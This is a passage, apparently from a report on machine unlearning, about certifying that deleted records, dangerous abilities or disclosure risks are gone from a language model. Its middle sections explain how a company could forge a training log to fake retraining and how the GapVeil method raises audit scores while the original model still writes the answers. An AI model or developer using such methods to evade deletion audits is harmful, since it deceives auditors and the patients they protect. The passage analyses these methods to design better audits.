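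Mickey Mouse got into the training data through people's own photographs, licensed for reuse and taken at places such as Disney World. A copy claim about the collection would be true, because the rule excluded images by licence, not by content. To conclude that the outputs are safe, a reader would also have to know that nothing left in the collection shows what Mickey Mouse looks like.

A broader deletion rule is hard to define. If a woman asks a developer to delete pictures of her, the developer has to decide whether to include family photos, or street scenes with her in the background. Bogen and colleagues point out that deletion laws tend to set concrete limits, such as the data linked to a user's account, while training collections seldom record whom each item concerns.

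A broader rule can also remove much more of the training text. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, deleting exact matches removed only about 0.05 per cent of the text, but the models could still reproduce up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages. The five-token rule reduced that share to about 1 per cent but removed about 31 per cent of the text, far more than most companies would give up to honour a deletion request.

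The 40 per cent figure probably overstates the danger to the patient who fears that a stranger will learn her diagnosis. Many of the passages that survived were standard wording, including citations in a fixed format and a passage from a genealogy website that repeats the same sentences for each surname. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for near-duplicates of some randomly chosen surviving passages and found them every time. A model retrained without the patient's file could still recite the hospital's standard discharge letter, but to recite her diagnosis it would need another source, such as a copy of her letter in her husband's file, or records of enough similar patients to infer it.

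### Copies gone, so the ability is gone

The official worried about misuse might receive a flawless record that all the hospital's protocols were destroyed. But she wants to know the easiest method still open to the actor, and destroying the files removes only the methods that depend on them.

Suppose a student could write a usable protocol in three weeks with the fine-tuned model, in four weeks with the base model that the company started from, and in five weeks with library books. If the company destroys the documents and the fine-tuned model, the student needs four weeks instead of three. Destroying them more thoroughly would not increase the delay. Deletion slows the student only by the difference between the fastest method and the next fastest, so the company has to investigate methods it does not control.

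Before deleting anything, the company can test how quickly some students finish the task with the base model. If they are about as fast as students with the fine-tuned model, deleting the hospital documents cannot achieve much. The test also covers retraining, because any retrained model will start from the same base.

Retained data can preserve an ability in the same way. If the company deletes 40 protocols at the official's request but keeps 60 others that describe the same technique, the retrained model can learn it from those. O'Brien and colleagues did keep hazardous biology out of their models by withholding documents, but they showed this with tests, which a list of the removed documents could not have replaced.

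A record of destruction would have misled a reader in the same way about Pirbright, which kept the genome sequences of its rinderpest viruses, and Paravision, which continued to sell face recognition.

### Little revealed about each record, so the ability is gone

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, and a dangerous skill may come from many. To find the limit for a group of k records, remove them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all k can change it by at most e^ε multiplied by itself k times. With δ at zero,

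Pr[Train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[Train(D without the k records) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 10 for a hundred. The factor rises from about 1.1 to about 22,000.

Let S contain every model that would give a student a working protocol, and suppose that training without any of a hundred relevant documents produces a model in S one time in a million. Adding one document raises the chance to at most 1.1 in a million, but adding all hundred could raise it to 2.2 per cent. The allowance δ grows even faster. A hundred documents multiply it by about 209,000, so a δ of one in 100,000 becomes greater than 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the probability.

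These figures are upper limits, and a real model may learn much less. But the official has good reason to expect it to learn something, because differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many records have in common. If a hundred protocols describe the same step, the model can learn the step even though no single protocol made much difference. The company could choose an ε of 0.01 per record, which gives an ε of 1 for the group, but that would require much more noise and produce a worse model. The company would also have to know how many documents teach the skill.

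Certified removal leads to a similar mistake. The proof establishes that the unlearned model is close to a retrained one, and the retrained one may have the ability. Because the definition applies in both directions, it also sets a lower limit:

Pr[unlearned model has the ability] ≥ e^(−ε) · (Pr[retrained model has it] − δ)

Suppose retraining without the listed protocols would still produce a capable model 95 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model has at least an 86 per cent chance of being capable too. A smaller ε brings this minimum closer to 95 per cent. In this case, a stronger proof of removal gives the official more reason to worry.

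### Outputs clean, so copies gone

An output filter is the simplest example of this error, because it hides text without changing the parameters. The man who wants his file deleted might therefore ask an expert to inspect the parameters instead of the answers. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this would not settle whether a record was removed either, because training can reach the same parameters with or without it.

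They compare training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. When one friend asks for her blocks back, the builder gives her identical, unused blocks from another friend and leaves the castle alone. Nobody who inspects the castle can tell whose blocks are in it.

In training, the equivalent of the identical block is a different batch of records that changes the parameters in almost the same way. Suppose the company offers a training log as proof that it retrained without the man's file. The log lists the saved parameters and the batch for each step. To check a step, an auditor repeats the update from the saved parameters with the listed batch and compares the result with the next saved set. She has to allow a small difference because different computers round numbers differently.

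A dishonest company can forge this log without retraining. It goes through the log of the original training run and finds each step whose batch included the man's file. For each of those steps, it does the following:

1. It draws records at random from the data without his file.
2. It forms many candidate batches from them.
3. It lists the candidate whose update ends closest to the next saved parameters.

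The model does not change at all, and the new log never mentions the file.

Large batches make this easier because each update is an average. Write σ² for the variance of the updates that single records would cause, b for the number of records in a batch, and a for a chosen distance. The chance that a random batch's update is at least a away from the overall average is then at most

σ² / (b · a²)

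With σ² = 1 and a = 0.1, this limit is 10 per cent for batches of 1,000 records and 1 per cent for batches of 10,000. Most large batches therefore change the parameters in nearly the same way, and the company can pick the best from many batches.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the forged steps came within about one millionth of the saved parameters. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 records, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth. They conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that a company used a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection.

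The experiment was a first demonstration, and Thudi and colleagues say that other ways of checking a log might detect the forgery. Forging also requires computing one update for every combination of deleted record, pass through the data and candidate batch. For one deleted record, six passes and 1,000 candidates, that is 6,000 updates. Gulati and Wunder needed only 150 to retrain a model of the kind in the hospital example, so honest retraining would take less computation there. Forgery saves computation when the original training took millions of updates.

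An honest retraining run could reach the forger's parameters, but it is unlikely to, because it would almost never use the batches that the forger picked. Thudi and colleagues call for constraints on the training process, and these low odds suggest one. After the deletion request arrives, an outsider could choose the random order in which the new run must read the records. The company could then no longer select batches to fit its old parameters.

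*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also holds that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, and proposes replacing them with a statistical condition on the model's outputs. An auditor can measure this, but a result about outputs supports a claim about information and does not answer the man's question about copies.

### An audit of a model that does not write the answers

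Tiwary and colleagues wanted to let companies give people evidence of a deletion. Their method gets very high audit scores even though the original model still writes the answers.

The audit compares two models that the company holds, the original and an unlearned version. For a given answer, it calculates how much less likely the unlearned model finds each token:

gap = average of [log p(original) − log p(unlearned)]

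The audit score is the AUC for distinguishing deleted records from retained ones using this gap, and a score of 1 means the gap separates them perfectly.

The first stage of the method, GapWiden, trains the model further to widen the gap for deleted records while keeping it near zero for retained ones. It aims for an average gap of at least 6 on the deleted records. A gap of 6 makes a typical token of a deleted answer about 400 times less likely, since e⁶ is about 400. Tiwary and colleagues use this stage only for unlearning methods that score poorly without it.

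Outsiders may notice such a large change because the model behaves strangely when they ask about certain people. The second stage, GapVeil, hides this. When a user asks a question, the original model writes a draft, and the system measures the gap for that draft. If the gap is small, the user receives the draft. If it is large, the system rejects the draft, blocks its content words and has the original model write another. It allows three new drafts. If none passes, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

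Tiwary and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the collection of invented biographies, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and eleven unlearning methods. With the largest of their three forget sets, the average audit score rose from 0.944 to 0.997. A second score measures how well the system resists an outsider who tries to identify the deleted records from its answers, where 1 means the outsider does no better than chance. That score rose from 0.753 to 0.993.

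These scores are good evidence that the unlearned model differs from the original in the intended places and that the answers reveal little, but not that the original has been deleted. Tiwary and colleagues write that "generation relies entirely on the base model", by which they mean the original, trained on the deleted records. The unlearned model only detects which drafts to reject. A company using this system must keep the original parameters for as long as the service runs, so its inventory for a copy target would include one more model.

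The method may also leave the patient worse off if someone steals the parameters. Tiwary and colleagues warn that an attacker who had the parameters could in theory use the widened gap to extract the records people asked to have deleted. They assume that the parameters stay confidential, and say that using the method on openly released models would carry severe privacy risks.

### Ability lost, so copies gone or nothing revealed

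An exam tests knowledge of a whole subject, so a single record may hardly affect the score. Suppose an unlearned model guesses on all of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions except three, which it answers correctly because it can still recite one of the hospital's protocols. Its expected score is about 25.2 per cent instead of 25. Scores from pure guessing typically vary by about 1.2 points, so a difference of 0.2 points is too small to notice. The result may satisfy the official, but it should not satisfy a hospital that wanted the protocol kept secret, because the model can still recite it.

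A low score is even weaker evidence that files were destroyed. The company's documents can remain on a server even if the model fails every question about them. A model can also be trained on a record and end up without the ability, as with the localized model that Shilov and colleagues built.

The other error is to assume that a model that can no longer answer correctly has nothing left to reveal. Before Tiwary and colleagues applied their own method, RMU and another unlearning method, WGA, seemed to make the 8-billion-parameter model forget very well. Its responses omitted, on average, 97 to 98 per cent of the new facts in the correct answers. But both methods had resistance scores of only about 0.48. By the score's formula, an outsider who saw only the answers could pick out the deleted person in about 76 per cent of pairs of one deleted and one newly invented person. For a retrained model,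 the figure was about 50 per cent.

The outsider's test looked for signs such as refusals and repeated phrases. Models trained with WGA tended to repeat themselves when asked about deleted people. A third method trains a model to prefer answers like "I don't know", which made the model recognisable by its refusals.

In the hospital example, a stranger could type in the names of everyone on a street. If the model answers smoothly about most of them but breaks down on one, he has reason to think that this person was a patient and asked for deletion. If the files came from a cancer clinic, he can also guess that the person had cancer, even though the model didn't disclose a diagnosis.

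Capability tests also assume a particular actor. Even if a student with a laptop recovers nothing in an afternoon, a blackmailer who has downloaded the parameters may relearn a good deal in a month. An information claim has to cover the observer the patient fears, who may be better equipped than the actor in the test.

### Bad results that mislead

The same confusion can make an honest company look guilty. Liu and colleagues found that a model retrained without a deleted passage sometimes still recites it word for word. An auditor who sees this may wrongly conclude that the company never deleted the passage.

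Their figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly one recitation counts against a company's claim to have deleted all exact copies. Suppose the auditor tests a passage that the old model could recite. The new model will recite it at most 100 per cent of the time if the company deleted nothing, and may still recite it 40 per cent of the time if the company deleted every exact copy. One recitation therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is false by at most 2.5. An auditor who initially put the chance of a false claim at 10 per cent should raise it to no more than about 22 per cent.

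Text that occurs nowhere else is much better evidence. If a model could still recite only 1 per cent of such passages after an honest deletion, one recitation could multiply the odds against an honest deletion by up to 100. An auditor should avoid testing with standard wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment by Liu and colleagues with a different model, found that the passages this model could complete included many software licences and other boilerplate. A common licence that a model can recite probably appeared in many places in its training data, so the recitation is weak evidence about any one document.

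In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model that completed a passage had usually trained on it, and they found no case of a model creatively composing a deleted passage. If a model recites a deleted passage, a sensible auditor would ask the company to search for altered copies before accusing it of lying.

She should also consider that someone may have scrambled the copies on purpose, as Liu and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments. Even their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could complete a text after training on versions with half the tokens replaced. A company could keep the substance of a text this way and still truthfully report that no exact copy remains.

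Suppose an artist in a copyright dispute complains that a model's output resembles her picture, and the developer retrains without the picture but gets a similar output. According to Bogen and colleagues, this doesn't show that her work was not the cause, because other copies or adaptations of the picture may remain in the training data. A different output after retraining wouldn't prove that her work was the cause either, because two training runs on identical data can produce quite different outputs. A fairer comparison would need several runs with the picture and several without it.

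A surviving file can mislead the official as well. If an inspector finds one of the protocols on an old laptop, the company's claim to have destroyed its copies is false, but the model may still be useless to the student. The discovery is a reason to check who had access to the laptop. As the mismatched book excerpts showed, even a correctly retrained model can fail a membership test because of a poor comparison group.

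### When evidence carries over

Sometimes evidence for one target also supports another. The clearest case is the destruction of the only copy of data that nobody can collect again. Suppose a hospital has a single tape of a patient's heart signals during a 1998 operation, and nobody has copied it, published figures from it or trained a model on it. Once a technician burns the tape, no future release can disclose the details of the signals, and nobody can reproduce them.

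That conclusion applies only to those signals. A cardiologist can still diagnose the patient's heart disease by examining him, and a surgeon who was present may remember that something went wrong. The case is much weaker for the hospital documents in the running example, because the hospital keeps the originals and doctors could examine most of the patients again.

A company can deliberately create data that can't be recovered from any other source by generating a random encryption key, which nobody can infer from other records or learn from a textbook. Cryptographic erasure relies on this, because evidence that every copy of the key has been destroyed is also evidence that nobody can read the files encrypted with it.

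The table gives a condition under which each of the six inferences would hold.

| Evidence that | Also supports the claim that | If |
|---|---|---|
| Copies are gone | Little is revealed | No model, summary or other record lets the observer work out the secret |
| Copies are gone | The ability is gone | Every other method would cost the actor at least the stated amount |
| Little is revealed | The ability is gone | The task is to find out the protected secret itself |
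| Little is revealed | Copies are gone | The observer can search everything the company holds and would learn something from any copy |
| The ability is gone | Copies are gone | The task is to find any surviving copy, and the actor can search everything the company holds |
| The ability is gone | Little is revealed | The task is to learn anything at all about the secret, and the actor is at least as well equipped as the observer |

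The condition in the third row is easy to meet when the danger is blackmail. The blackmailer is trying to learn the diagnosis, so a proven limit on what the model reveals also limits his success, even if he has unlimited computing power. The two rows that end in "copies are gone" require a search of the company's entire storage, which no amount of questioning the model can replace.

Certified removal offers another way to connect an information claim to a capability claim, if the company also tests retrained models. The set S in the definition can be any set of models, including all those from which a named actor could recover the ability with ten hours of further training. If retraining produces such a model at most 1 per cent of the time, then with ε = 0.1 the unlearned model is in that set with a probability of at most 1.1 per cent plus δ. The company would have to support the 1 per cent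 figure with relearning tests on many retrained models, since a handful cannot establish so small a rate. It would also need a proof about the parameters themselves rather than similar exam scores, because two models with the same score can relearn at very different speeds.

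## Writing a certificate for an unlearned model

Evidence for one certification target rarely supports another, so a company that wants to certify all three needs a separate statement for each. The case below is invented.

### Three statements for an invented case

A supplier of hospital software fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 hospital records. It must now delete 200 of them: 160 files, each about a different patient, and 40 protocols for working with a dangerous pathogen. The supplier adjusts the fine-tuned model, version 2.0, with an approximate unlearning method and calls the result version 2.1. Customers can query version 2.1 through a website but cannot download it.

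The supplier's statement on copies could read:

> By 28 September 2026, we had destroyed the 25 items in Annex A, including the 200 records, version 2.0 and all its checkpoints, so that even a state-of-the-art laboratory could not feasibly recover them. We still hold one backup tape, which we will destroy by 15 December. We are also keeping version 2.1, which we made from a model trained on the records. Our evidence is the erasure log and the auditor's search of 59 randomly chosen storage locations, which found no other copies. We signed this certificate on 30 September 2026.

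The evidence supports saying that if 5 per cent of the supplier's storage locations still held a copy, a random search of 59 locations would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The supplier should not claim that no other copy exists, because the search could easily have missed a copy on a single laptop.

For capability, the supplier proposes:

> A student with two years of university biology, using version 2.1 through the website and a search engine, needs at least six months to write a usable protocol for the pathogen. The evidence is that version 2.1 answered 26 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly on 21 September 2026. This certificate was signed on 30 September 2026.

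The evidence does not support this promise, so the auditor should refuse to endorse it. Nobody timed a student on the task, and a student might finish in a month with the search engine alone. After a timed trial with and without the model, the supplier could more reasonably promise that version 2.1 saves such a student at most two weeks.

The statement on disclosure could read:

> If a stranger knows a patient's name, age and address and asks version 2.1 up to 1,000 questions through the website, his chance of picking the patient's diagnosis from ten equally plausible ones rises by at most six percentage points on average. We make no promise about anyone who has version 2.0, saved answers from it, or the parameters of version 2.1. Our evidence for the six-point limit is that testers picked correctly for 17 of 160 patients between 15 and 25 September 2026. We signed this certificate on 30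 September 2026.

The evidence supports this statement, but only because the threshold is six points. Guessing would give 16 correct answers on average, but testers with a true success rate of nearly 16 per cent would still score 17 or lower about one time in 20. To promise a gain of at most one point, the supplier would need a test on over 2,000 patients.

The promise is also about an average, so it could hold even if the model always reveals two patients' diagnoses. To promise anything about an individual patient, the certificate needs a threshold that applies to each patient.

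### Rewriting two vague claims

"The model no longer knows the protocols" could mean that it cannot recite them, cannot answer questions about them or cannot help anyone use them. An auditor can check this version: "Between 15 and 25 September, we gave version 2.1 the first 50 tokens of each passage in the 40 protocols, 1,000 times per passage. It never produced the next 50 tokens exactly." For any one passage, this result makes a success rate above 0.3 per cent per attempt unlikely. The test did not check for paraphrases.

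"All data has been removed" may refer to storage, which the statement on copies covers, or to training. A checkable statement about training would be "The training run of 12 September started from the public base model, loaded no saved optimizer state and read only the 800 records in Annex B." This supplier cannot say that, because it adjusted a model that had already learned from all 1,000 records. Gulati and Wunder retrained a small model on 800 records with little computation, so the supplier would probably do better to retrain than to soften the wording.

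### Who chooses the tests

A supplier that chooses its own tests can keep running them until the model passes one. If a model that has forgotten nothing has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. A supplier that knows the test in advance can also train the model on the audit statistic, as Tiwary and colleagues did.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, therefore has the auditor choose the methods, measurements and success criteria. It recommends that auditors register these before seeing results, and that companies neither watch the tests nor train on them. The company may correct factual errors in a draft report. In the invented case, the regulator could set the targets and minimum thresholds, and the auditor could choose the prompts after the supplier has frozen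 version 2.1.

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than past accounts, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the people who will rely on the report. A criterion such as an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 would not be understandable to a patient if the supplier sent it without explanation.

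The auditor's income can also influence the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that payment should not depend on the findings, but that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. It reports that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all suppliers pay into.

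### What the auditor needs to see

| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Answers from version 2.1 | Test what a customer could learn |
| Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Check whether the adjustment affected the right 200 records |
| Parameters of version 2.1 | Run relearning tests and look for information left inside the model |
| The 1,000 records and the training logs | Write prompts, build comparison groups and check what each training run read |
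| Storage systems and purchase records | Search for unlisted copies |

Computing time is a poor reason to refuse access. Gulati and Wunder took 0.067 seconds per record to compare how well two versions of a model predicted the record, and 0.033 seconds when they used only the released version. Comparing all 1,000 records would take about a minute on their graphics processor. If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* advises the auditor to draw an adverse inference. The auditor should also confirm that the model she tested is the one customers use, for example by comparing the files' hashes.

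The certificate for copies complicates the other two, because the auditor needs the 200 records and version 2.0 for her tests, and the supplier has promised to destroy both. The supplier should freeze version 2.1, let the auditor test it, destroy the records and the old version, and only then sign. The inventory should also list the auditor's own copies.

Afterwards, nobody can repeat the comparison with version 2.0, but the hospital can repeat the disclosure test if it lawfully keeps the original files. Its staff can question the model through the website without returning the files to the supplier.

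### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, she does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still add meaningfully to the reader's confidence. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that the conclusion is worded positively for reasonable assurance and negatively for limited assurance. It adds that no auditor can give absolute assurance, because the risk never falls to zero.

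A positive conclusion about the copies would be "In our opinion, the supplier has destroyed the 25 listed items." The negative form is "We found nothing that leads us to believe that the supplier has not destroyed them." An auditor can honestly write the second after much less searching, but a hurried reader may take the two to mean the same thing.

Reasonable assurance also requires the auditor to examine the company's internal controls, not only ask staff about them. She might ask the supplier to delete a harmless test file and then check whether it disappears from every backup. Such checks make reasonable assurance realistic for the listed copies. Limited assurance suits the disclosure statement better, since new questions might extract more from the model than the testers did. She has too little evidence to give either level of assurance on the capability statement.

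If an auditor cannot obtain enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be adequate, the IAASB requires her to decline to give a conclusion or to withdraw. She may agree to new terms only with a reasonable justification, so the supplier can't switch to limited assurance just because early results look bad. If the terms do change, she may not disregard the evidence she already has.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit for whole companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with access to a system's outputs and largely trust what the company tells them. At the highest, which the paper considers infeasible today, they assume the company may be actively deceiving them. The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that the lowest level could cost $300,000 to $600,000. A small supplier could not pay that for every deletion request, but its auditor can still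 state whether she checked for deception or took the supplier's word.

### How hard to inspect

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat an audit as a game. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by the ε of certified removal. A smaller ε means a more thorough deletion but a less accurate model. The auditor chooses a number of inspections, m, without knowing ε, and the company pays a fine if it fails any of them. Leaving out false alarms, their model gives

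chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mε)

With p for the fine and c for the cost of one inspection, the auditor's best choice is

m = (1/ε) · ln(pε/c)

if ε is greater than c/p. Otherwise, inspecting costs more than it brings in. As ε grows beyond c/p, the best number of inspections first rises and then falls, because careless unlearning is easier to detect.

Their most surprising result is that when the fine and the share of records to delete are both high, the auditor can inspect less and still catch the company more often. This happens because thorough unlearning lowers the model's accuracy more when more people request deletion, so the company chooses a larger ε.

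The decrease is small with Lin and colleagues' settings. If the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection, their equations give an average of about 3 inspections when 1 per cent of the records need deleting, 7.4 at 4.6 per cent and 7.2 at 20 per cent, the share in the invented case. If the fine is below about 14 times the cost, the number never falls. Meanwhile, ε rises from 0.06 to 0.175, so the patients have less protection even though the auditor makes the best choice for her budget.

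These numbers rest on assumptions that make them unsuitable for the supplier, whose language model has no known ε. Lin and colleagues set their model's scale using a 7,850-parameter classifier of handwritten digits, and their formula for lost accuracy comes from a theory that requires a convex loss.

They also assume that the auditor has an ideal test, and their formula overstates even that test's chance of detection. At ε = 0.175 and a false alarm rate (FPR) of 5 per cent, the formula gives a 20 per cent chance of detection per inspection. But their first lemma also implies that the chance under certified removal is at most e^ε · FPR + δ. With a negligible δ, that limit is only 6 per cent, hardly more than the false alarm rate.

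More tests of the same model would not help much. Lin and colleagues treat inspections as independent, but acknowledge that tests of one model may share errors. Seven tests of one model amount to one larger test, so if their combined false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the 6 per cent limit applies to all seven together. Independent results would require the supplier to repeat its training and unlearning for each inspection, as in the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues. Independence is a better assumption for searches of randomly chosen storage locations.

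If the seven inspections were independent and each had a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a company that had retrained perfectly would fail at least one about 30 per cent of the time. A fine for any single failure would then often punish honest companies.

The auditor in the model also counts fines as income, which conflicts with the principle that an auditor's pay should not depend on what she finds. Lin and colleagues point out that China recently reduced required audits while some EU countries increased theirs, which is consistent with the model. These two cases are weak support because they differ in many other ways, and especially because Lin and colleagues infer China's high number of deletion requests instead of measuring it.

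A regulator can still use the general idea that a high fine allows fewer inspections, but should base the number of inspections on the harm a missed failure would cause. Lin and colleagues also find that announcing this number in advance always improves the auditor's overall result, although the company may unlearn less thoroughly if the auditor cares enough about revenue. The auditor can announce the number and still keep the test questions secret.

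### Events that end a certificate

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each certificate state the conditions it depends on and which changes require a new review. The table applies this to the three statements, assuming that the supplier has replaced the capability statement with one it can support. "Void" means that nobody should rely on the statement any longer, and "suspended" means that someone has to check it again before anyone relies on it.

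| Event | Copies | Capability | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier restores a backup with the deleted records | Void | Stands | Stands |
| The supplier trains version 2.1 further | Stands if no deleted record was used | Void | Void |
| The supplier changes a filter, the model's standing instructions or its search tools | Stands | Void | Void |
| The supplier releases the parameters of version 2.1 | Stands | Void | Void |
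| Researchers publish a new attack | Stands | Suspended | Suspended |
| A copy of version 2.0 appears online | Suspended | Void | Void |

A void statement may still be literally true. For example, after the parameters are released, a stranger who uses only the website learns no more than before, but anyone can now download the model and avoid the website's limits.

Even an update unrelated to the deletion requires new tests, because it can change the measurements, as it did in Gulati and Wunder's control runs. A supplier that updates its model every week would have to test every week or certify one version that it leaves unchanged. The supplier should tell the auditor about changes in advance, and the certificate should have an expiry date in case nobody notices a change.

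### Reasonable efforts or a stated result

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers should decide what counts as reasonable best efforts rather than expect perfect results. They suggest that regulators might not seek massive fines against a company that removed the specified data and properly tried to suppress related outputs, even if its model still produces something similar. Some privacy laws already make allowances when a deletion would take disproportionate effort. The high rate of false alarms in a strict audit supports this view, since a company can do everything right and still fail it.

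The problem with certifying effort is that the effort may achieve nothing. None of the approximate methods that Gulati and Wunder tried met all their conditions. A supplier could repeat that work, document it carefully and truthfully certify reasonable efforts, while the patient's diagnosis remained as easy to extract as before. She could not tell from the certificate whether she was safer. Bogen and colleagues themselves expect regulators to judge suppression partly by its result, measured by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards.

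A defender of the efforts standard could reply that suppliers who must certify results will choose results that are easy to achieve. A supplier could, for example, certify an inventory with one item on it. This danger is real, so the regulator should set the target and the minimum threshold before the supplier starts work.

The two views are compatible if the penalty depends on the supplier's efforts and the certificate's wording depends on the results. A surgeon who took reasonable care may owe no damages when an operation fails, but must still state in the discharge letter that part of the tumour remains. If the supplier's best attempt leaves a stranger with a gain of 15 percentage points, the regulator may choose not to fine the supplier. The supplier should still report the 15 points and should not issue a certificate with a threshold of six.
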